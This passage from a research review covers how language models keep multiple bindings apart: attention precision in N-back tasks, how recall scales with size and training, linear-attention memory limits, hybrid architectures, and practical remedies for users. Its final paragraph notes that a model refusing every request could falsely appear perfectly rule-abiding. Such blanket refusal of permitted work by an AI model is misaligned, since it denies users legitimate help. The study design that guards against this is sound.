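| Remove the target's letter information instead | −1.54 |

Removing the competing letters helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. The random directions had almost no effect, so the gain came from removing letter information rather than from disturbing the activations. The median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate hardly changed. Larger models tended to gain more. Qwen2.5-14B's d′ on the 3-back task rose from 1.60 to 3.38, above its unaided score of 2.42 on the easier 2-back task.

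Part of the difference between the two treatments comes from their scope. Sharpening three heads can remove only the unwanted information that those heads pass on, whereas the other treatment acts on every head and layer. If many heads each contribute a little interference, we would expect sharpening three of them to produce only a small gain.

A more serious problem is that the experimenter has to know which letter is the target. Leaving only that letter at full strength marks it out, so the treatment gives the model a hint as well as removing interference. Gong acknowledges that the treatment is therefore unsuitable as a practical remedy and uses it only to test the cause.

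The treatment probably also changes where attention goes, because heads compute their attention scores from the same activations that Gong edited, and they find items partly by their letters. If weakening a lure's letter lowered its attention score from 4 to 2, its weight relative to the target's would fall by a factor of about seven. Some of the improvement could therefore come from weaker attention to lures, which would fit the precision account.

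Neither control rules this out. A cleaner test would freeze the attention weights at their original values and remove the competing letters only from the information the heads pass on. If d′ rose as much as before, the gain could not come from better-directed attention.

### Why a second layer helps

Gong also trained small transformers from scratch on the N-back task. Those with a single attention layer and no residual stream got worse as N grew, with d′ falling from 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back.

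Precise attention isn't enough for such a model. Its head might, for example, always split its attention in the same way between the current letter and the target. If the only letters are b and k, the outputs for "b, b" and "k, k" then add up to the same total as the outputs for "b, k" and "k, b", whatever numbers represent the letters. A simple threshold on the output therefore can't separate the matches from the mismatches. When Gong fixed the attention of trained models in this way, d′ fell almost to zero.

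A model can detect a match only if its attention depends on whether the letters are equal. Accordingly, d′ was higher in models whose attention to the target differed more between matches and non-matches. How sharply a model distinguished the target's position from neighbouring positions did not predict d′ or errors on lures.

Changing softmax to sigmoid or top-k attention raised performance and made the decline with N less steep, but changing it to scalable softmax did not. That is consistent with scalable softmax's purpose of preventing dilution in long inputs, since every sequence here had the same length regardless of N.

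With two layers and a residual stream, the decline disappeared. The first layer can copy the target letter to the current position, and the next step can compare the two letters directly, without competition from the rest of the sequence. With learned position codes, d′ stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N. Two-layer models still failed if their position codes couldn't single out a particular earlier place.

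So the precision limit that affects one-layer models doesn't have to affect deeper ones. The pretrained models had 6 to 48 layers, enough for the two-step solution that Xiong and colleagues had also found in small transformers. The pretrained models' poor scores must therefore come from what they learned rather than from a lack of layers. Their attention may still be imprecise, because a model can have enough layers for a good solution and never learn it.

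### From letters to names and attributes

N-back differs from binding in ways that could change the result. In N-back, the model must check the letter at a given position, and searching for the current letter leads it to the lure, which is the same letter at the wrong position. A binding question such as "What does Pete love?" includes a name that appears only once in the list, so models can find Pete by name even when their signal for his position is imprecise.

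The sequences are also short. With 24 letters and a gap of 5, the target would still get 87% of the attention. N-back can therefore show what goes wrong when there are few competitors, but it provides little evidence about dilution in a list of a thousand facts.

To show that models misread attributes in the same way, an experiment would need to start with cases where a model answers "jam" when Pete loves pie. If the model is misreading the food, the heads that retrieve it should put most of their attention on "pie" about as often as they do when the model is right. Forcing the rest of their attention onto "pie" should make little difference, but removing the other foods from what the heads pass on, while keeping attention fixed, should restore the right answer. If redirecting attention fixed most of the errors instead, attention must have missed the item.

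Guo and colleagues ran the closest experiment, using variables whose values change. Their results point towards attention missing the item. They measured how Qwen2.5-7B divided its attention between the old values and the current one. Adjusted for input length, the old values' share was 19 percentage points higher when the model wrongly gave an old value than when it was right.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether this caused the errors. In failed runs, they replaced the old values' keys, the vectors that attention compares with the query, with keys from similar prompts that the model had answered correctly. This moved the difference between the right and wrong answers' scores 49% of the way to its level in successful runs. Replacing the current value's key made the errors worse.

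In the much smaller Pythia-160M, removing the heads that favoured old values corrected 38% of errors, compared with 9% for random heads from the same layers. The part of these heads that passes information on worked normally, transmitting whatever the heads attended to. Redirecting attention towards the current value without retraining corrected most old-value errors in models from several families and kept nearly all the answers that were already right.

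This conflicts with Gong's findings less than it first appears to. Old values are also lures, and in both studies attention mostly favoured the lures when they misled the model. Gong's evidence that models attend to the right item but misread it comes from matches the model missed, where the current letter did appear at the target position.

Evidence from other tasks is also mixed. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that a small reasoning model attended far more to distracting text when its answers were wrong. But in tests of a model on long documents with images, *MMLongCite* (2025) found that attending to the right evidence was necessary but not enough for a correct answer. Both findings are correlations, so the attention patterns could result from the errors rather than cause them.

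There is less evidence for ordinary lists, where each name has one attribute that never changes. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models two keys with different values, such as "apple" and "banana", with filler after each, and asked for the first key's value. When Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong value after 256-token stretches of filler, a probe on its last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time. With 512-token stretches, the rate fell to 39%, still well above the 2% expected by chance.

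Karim and colleagues also restored the right answer by copying the output of late attention layers from a successful run into a failed one. This shows that the attention output in the failed run was inadequate, but not why. The heads could have attended to the wrong value, or attended to the right one and passed on a corrupted version of it.

For lists of eight bindings, Ravulapalli and colleagues' probes recovered the right attribute on only about a third of the questions that models got wrong. In the other cases, information about the attribute may never have reached the end of the question. The researchers did not measure attention, which could show whether the heads attended to the attribute.

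## Do larger models, more training or other architectures raise the limit?

Larger models usually keep more bindings apart, but a small model with good training can beat a much larger one. Even very small transformers can learn to recall several bindings when trained on that task. Models with a fixed-size memory face a storage limit that ordinary transformers don't, although adding a few attention layers removes most of the disadvantage. Users can't change an existing model's size, training or architecture, but they can ask about fewer items at a time and keep outdated values out of the input.

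### Capacity grows with size in small models

Ravulapalli and Chadha compared K50, the load at which a model retains half its recall, with N, its number of parameters. The best fit was

K50 = c × N^0.82,

where c is a constant. Doubling a model's size therefore multiplies K50 by 2^0.82, or about 1.8. The interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, so the true factor could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4.

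The fit uses 11 models from four families, none with more than 3 billion parameters. Leaving out any one model changes the exponent by at most 0.11. The area under the recall curve also rises with model size, so the trend doesn't depend on using K50 as the measure.

But individual models can be far from the fitted line. The line gives a K50 of about 13.5 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but OPT-1.3B's was 38.1. OLMo-2-1B is about as large, but the fit excludes it because its K50 was above the highest load tested.

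Size may also help less when a task requires high reliability, because models with a higher K50 tended to have gentler slopes. On the fitted curve, a model with slope β retains 90% of its recall up to a load of

K90 = K50 / 9^(1/β).

Suppose a larger model has a K50 of 16 instead of 8, but a slope of 1.0 instead of 1.2. Its K90, a stricter standard, is then 1.8 instead of 1.3, a gain of only about 40%. The fitted curves are least reliable at such small loads, and Ravulapalli and Chadha did not measure how the exponent changes with the standard.

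### Training can matter more than size

The results were different in the sweep of models up to 12 billion parameters, which used k*, the smallest tested load at which recall was below the halfway point.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | k* |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.41, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9, 12 | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 | 3, 10, 24 (the highest load tested), 16 |

If Pythia had followed the size law, capacity would have grown about 16-fold from the smallest of these models to the largest. Qwen2.5 improved much more, though not at every step.

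The median k* was 3 for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. The difference remained significant when Ravulapalli and Chadha counted model families instead of individual models (p = 0.012). But "recipe" covers the data, the architecture and everything else that differed between the groups, so the comparison doesn't show which of these raised k*. The groups also overlap. OLMoE, a newer model, has a k* of 6, while the older OPT-6.7B has a k* of 24.

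Post-training left k* unchanged in OLMo-2-7B at every stage, although the tuned version recalled lists of eight much better.

The size law and the flat Pythia results can both be right. The law covers models up to 3 billion parameters, and Pythia's k* did double between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, though the law predicts a nearly fivefold rise over that range. k* is also a coarser measure from a different set-up. In the K50 data, the recipe had no detectable effect once the researchers accounted for size, but only three of the 11 models were newer, and the largest of those had 1.5 billion parameters. Full recall curves for larger models would show whether the difference between recipes reappears.

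Neither result supports a forecast for frontier models. Even if the power law held, going from a billion parameters to a trillion could multiply K50 by anything from about 100 to 5,700, given the interval for the exponent. Newer small models already do much better than the law predicts. In *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B correctly answered at least 99% of questions about dictionaries of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood". The law predicts that a model this small would lose half its recall at about nine bindings. The model's training, its architecture and the chat format of the prompts could all have contributed to its higher accuracy.

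The effect of size also depends on the task. On Drożdż and Heilbron's short stories, Pythia's accuracy rose with every increase in size, from 54% at 70 million parameters to 90% at 12 billion (guessing would score 50%). Larger Pythia models therefore follow entities better, even though their k* stays flat as size increases.

### A longer input window does not help by itself

Wang and Sun tested whether a model's size or the length of its input window predicts how well it resists interference from overwritten values. They scored 30 open models by the area under each model's curve of accuracy against the number of updates, then compared the scores with size and window length.

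Model size significantly predicted resistance to interference (p = 0.005), while context window length had almost no effect (p = 0.89). Among models with windows of about 128,000 tokens, the rank correlation between size and resistance was about 0.82. But size and window length together explained only 26% of the variation across the 30 models, so differences in training could explain much of the rest.

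Wang and Sun also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, did no better than ordinary models with a similar total number of parameters, and often did worse. They suggest that the number of parameters used for each token matters more than the total, but they did not test this separately.

### Does training on code help?

Training on code could be one reason newer recipes work better, since a program often uses a variable many lines after setting it. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) compared models with versions that had trained further on code. Each text described the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 operations, such as moving a map from one box to another. The model then had to state what each box contained.

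Extra training on code clearly helped DeepSeek 7B and Llama 2 13B and 70B with boxes whose contents had changed. The gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B. Extra training on mathematics did not consistently help. Instruction tuning and similar methods helped the original models more consistently than the code-trained ones.

The code-trained versions had also trained on more tokens, up to 2 trillion extra in DeepSeek's case. The comparison included no versions trained on the same amount of extra ordinary text, so it can't fully separate the effect of code from that of more training.

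The benefit of code training may also have more to do with following changes than with holding bindings. The original Llama 7B was right 98% of the time about boxes that no operation had affected, but only 4% of the time about the others. Llama 2 70B was already close to its maximum on unaffected boxes without extra code. Code training clearly improved accuracy on these boxes only in the 13-billion-parameter model.

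Drożdż and Heilbron question whether models need large amounts of code to learn to track entities. After training on 300 billion tokens of mostly ordinary language, Pythia-410M matched human accuracy on the study's stories. But the training data included some code, so the result doesn't show that a model could do this without any.

### Training directly on the recall task

Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained transformers with 1.3 to 5 million parameters from scratch on lists of bindings. The number of training steps needed rose steeply with the load K. In two independent implementations, the median was approximately

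766 × K^2.58 and 667 × K^2.12.

The formulas imply that doubling the number of bindings takes about four to six times as many steps. For eight bindings, they give roughly 164,000 and 55,000 steps. The second exponent is especially uncertain, because it falls to 1.7 without the two runs with eight bindings.

These medians count only the runs that succeeded. If 40% of runs learn the task within the time allowed, for example, the median is the time by which 20% of all runs had learned it. If the failure rate changes with load, the training time needed for longer lists could grow faster or more slowly than the exponents imply.

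One transformer with 5 million parameters learned about 3.7 bindings, while the size law predicts a K50 of 0.14 for a model that small. The 3.7 comes from the share of training runs that succeeded at each load, whereas K50 describes how a finished model's recall falls as load increases, so the difference is not a 26-fold gain from training.

The predicted K50 of 0.14 is also impossible. Retained recall is 1 at a load of one by definition, so it can only fall to one half at a higher load. The fitted line reaches a K50 of one at about 54 million parameters, so it has no meaning below that size. The experiment does show that a tiny transformer can learn to keep several bindings apart.

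It is less clear whether practice on artificial lists improves other abilities. Ravulapalli and Chadha cite *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks* (2024), in which training on artificial key–value retrieval improved question answering across several documents. They also cite *HELMET* (2025), which found that scores on artificial retrieval tests don't reliably predict performance on other long-text tasks. A fair test would compare such training with the same amount of ordinary training, using names and attributes the model had not practised on.

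### Fixed-size memories have a storage limit

A standard transformer stores separate vectors for every token, so its memory grows with the input. Linear-attention and recurrent models compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory, so they need far fewer computing resources for long inputs. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that with 32,000 tokens, one layer of full attention in a 7-billion-parameter model needs 512 megabytes of memory, while a layer with a fixed-size memory needs about 1 megabyte.

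In its simplest form, linear attention stores each pair by adding it to a matrix S. If k is the key vector that identifies Pete and v is the value vector for pie, the update is

new S = S + v kᵀ.

A query q then retrieves

S q = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + v_K(k_K·q).

If q matches Pete's key and is perpendicular to everyone else's, the memory returns only pie. But a space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular keys, so storing more than d pairs makes some crosstalk unavoidable. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag et al., 2021) uses this view to discuss the limits of linear attention. The survey *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) summarizes its argument as saying that a finite memory must reach its capacity if a model keeps adding associations to it.

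They proposed an update along the lines of the *delta rule*, which corrects what the memory currently returns for a key:

new S = S + β(v − S k)kᵀ.

When β is 1 and k has length 1, looking up k afterwards returns exactly v. If Pete stops loving pie and starts loving jam, jam replaces pie in the memory, whereas a standard transformer keeps the vectors for both. This should help when a value changes, but it doesn't remove the limit on how many different keys fit.

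The limit matters for ordinary text too. According to Merrill and colleagues, Arora and others attributed most of the gap in next-word prediction between recurrent models and transformers to differences in how well they recall information from the input. *Zoology*, a 2023 paper by Arora and colleagues, also introduced multi-query associative recall, a test that researchers still use, in which a model must return several of the values from random key–value pairs in its input.

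Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out that for reliable recall on this test, the memory of the recurrent model Mamba has to grow in proportion to the number of facts multiplied by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. They also proved that slower growth is not enough. Clarkson and colleagues found the same growth rate sufficient for artificial stores.

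Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found that a model with a memory of S numbers could retrieve about S/32 pairs with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and about S/36 with 32,768. Adding parameters without enlarging the memory made little difference. Recall fell smoothly as the number of pairs grew, as it does in transformers.

By this rule, a single layer of the size used in their language models should retrieve about 3,600 pairs. When the researchers trained such layers on lists of 4,096 pairs, a layer with the delta rule retrieved 3,442 and one without it retrieved 3,018. A fixed-size memory can therefore hold far more bindings than most lists in this research contain.

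Ordinary language training doesn't teach models to use that capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models with about 340 million parameters on web text, then had them repeat a passage of 2,048 tokens, giving them the correct previous tokens at every step. A standard transformer predicted 95% of the tokens correctly and a delta-rule model 56%. With 4,096 tokens, the delta-rule model scored about 50%, little better than when it hadn't seen the passage.

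Fine-tuning on copying raised the model's score at that length to 99.8%, so a lack of capacity was not the problem. But the fine-tuning also lowered its accuracy on unseen text from 49% to 22%.

The researchers suggest that ordinary text seldom requires recall, so models get too little training in it. Only 1.7% of the tokens in their sample completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same text. In a milder change to training, they repeated some sentences in the training text and gave extra weight to tokens that were easier to predict with a longer context. Using both methods for the last fifth of training raised accuracy at extracting facts from documents by an average of 18.5 percentage points but made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

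A better way of updating the memory can also help. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates erasing old information from writing new information, and it achieved better average results than the earlier version with the same amount of memory.

### Hybrids combine both kinds of memory

Most designs can combine linear and full attention. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that recall improved as the share of full-attention layers rose. With one full-attention layer for every three linear ones, most hybrids came close to or exceeded the recall of a model that used only full attention. The ratio hardly affected general language modelling.

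Zeng and colleagues found that in Qwen3.5-9B, a full-attention layer retrieves the answer from the dictionary, while the linear-attention layers just before it determine which entry it retrieves. When they copied the output of those linear-attention layers from a question about one key into a question about another, the model gave the first key's value 99% of the time. The dictionary can therefore stay in the full-attention layer's growing memory, and the linear-attention layers' fixed-size memory only has to carry which entry to retrieve.

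The few attention layers in a hybrid model are therefore important. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a hybrid on step-by-step reasoning can damage its recall over long distances.

Merrill and colleagues compared the transformer Olmo 3 7B with a hybrid of nearly the same size and training, in one of the most closely matched large-scale comparisons. On RULER, a collection of long-text tests, the hybrid scored 93% and the transformer 96% with inputs of 4,000 tokens. With 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 77% and the transformer 71%. But the hybrid's linear layers, which have a fixed-size memory, replaced attention layers that covered only nearby text, so the result doesn't show that they are better at recall than full attention.

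Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, tested the same two models on binding. Each text linked two entities to different attributes and continued with 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler, after which the model had to choose the entity with a particular attribute. The hybrid did better than chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at intermediate distances. This suggests that the transformer systematically preferred the wrong entity, because a model that had only lost the binding would score about 50%. The test used only two entities, so it doesn't measure how either model copes with a higher load.

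The hybrid's advantage almost disappeared when the next token continued a sequence that had already appeared in the text. Among smaller models, a purely recurrent network was clearly worse at predicting such tokens than a transformer or a hybrid. Li and Merrill conclude that recurrent layers help a model follow a changing situation and attention helps it recover earlier wording.

Some tasks need both abilities. One example is predicting the result of a program that defines a long list of zeros and ones, repeatedly swaps the values of a few variables, and then uses one variable to pick an item from the list. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can solve this task at any length, that a recurrent model cannot, and that a transformer cannot either if a widely held conjecture about computational complexity is true. In their experiments with trained models, the hybrid stayed accurate as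 the task grew and the other two got worse.

### What can users do?

Asking for fewer values at once has the most direct support. In Wang and Sun's fixed-length test, models did much better when they had to report fewer keys from the same amount of text. A follow-up could compare requesting all the values in one answer, in small groups, and in separate prompts. If separate prompts worked much better, splitting up a request would be worth the extra prompts.

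Another option is to keep current values outside the model. A program can store each setting in a table, update it when it changes, and give the model only the entries it needs. This removes old values and unrelated bindings from the input. It is consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that frontier models made no errors when the input stated the final contents directly.

The record has to be correct, however. If each new value replaces the old one, only the last update to a setting matters, but if each update depends on the one before, mistakes accumulate. If a model has a 99.9% chance of applying each such update correctly and its errors are independent, it has only about a 90% chance of applying 100 of them without a mistake. Ordinary software is safer for any update that follows a fixed rule.

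The wording of a question can matter too. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in some documents so that their small models had to rely on the text rather than on their training. The transformer gave the replacement answer 16% of the time with the original questions, and 74% of the time when the prompt ended with the four words that came just before the answer in the document. The best linear-attention model improved from 14% to 60%. Someone querying a list of settings could therefore try repeating the list's exact format, such as "timeout:", and compare the results with those from an ordinary question.

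Absolute recall is more useful than K50 for choosing a model. Suppose a task needs 90% recall, chance is 4%, and a model's single-binding ceiling is 95%. The model must retain (0.90 − 0.04) / (0.95 − 0.04), or about 95%, of its above-chance recall with one binding, whereas K50 is defined by retaining only 50%. If filler lowers the ceiling to 85%, the model can't meet the requirement even with one binding. Ravulapalli and Chadha recommend reporting which combinations of load and filler meet a required level of recall.

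Better recall may not lead to better actions, though. A model could remember a rule and still break it. If r is the probability that the model recalls every rule it needs, e₁ its rate of violations when it does, and e₀ its rate when it doesn't, the overall rate is

r × e₁ + (1 − r) × e₀.

Suppose e₁ is 2% and e₀ is 30%. Raising recall, r, from 80% to 95% cuts the violation rate from 7.6% to 3.4%. If e₁ and e₀ were equal, the same increase in recall would not change it.

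To find out which is closer to the truth, Ravulapalli and Chadha propose having a model do the same tasks with either a retrieval aid, such as an external record, or a matched control, assigned at random. Researchers would score what the model recalled separately from what it did. They would also include requests that the rules allow, because a model that refused everything would otherwise appear to follow the rules perfectly.
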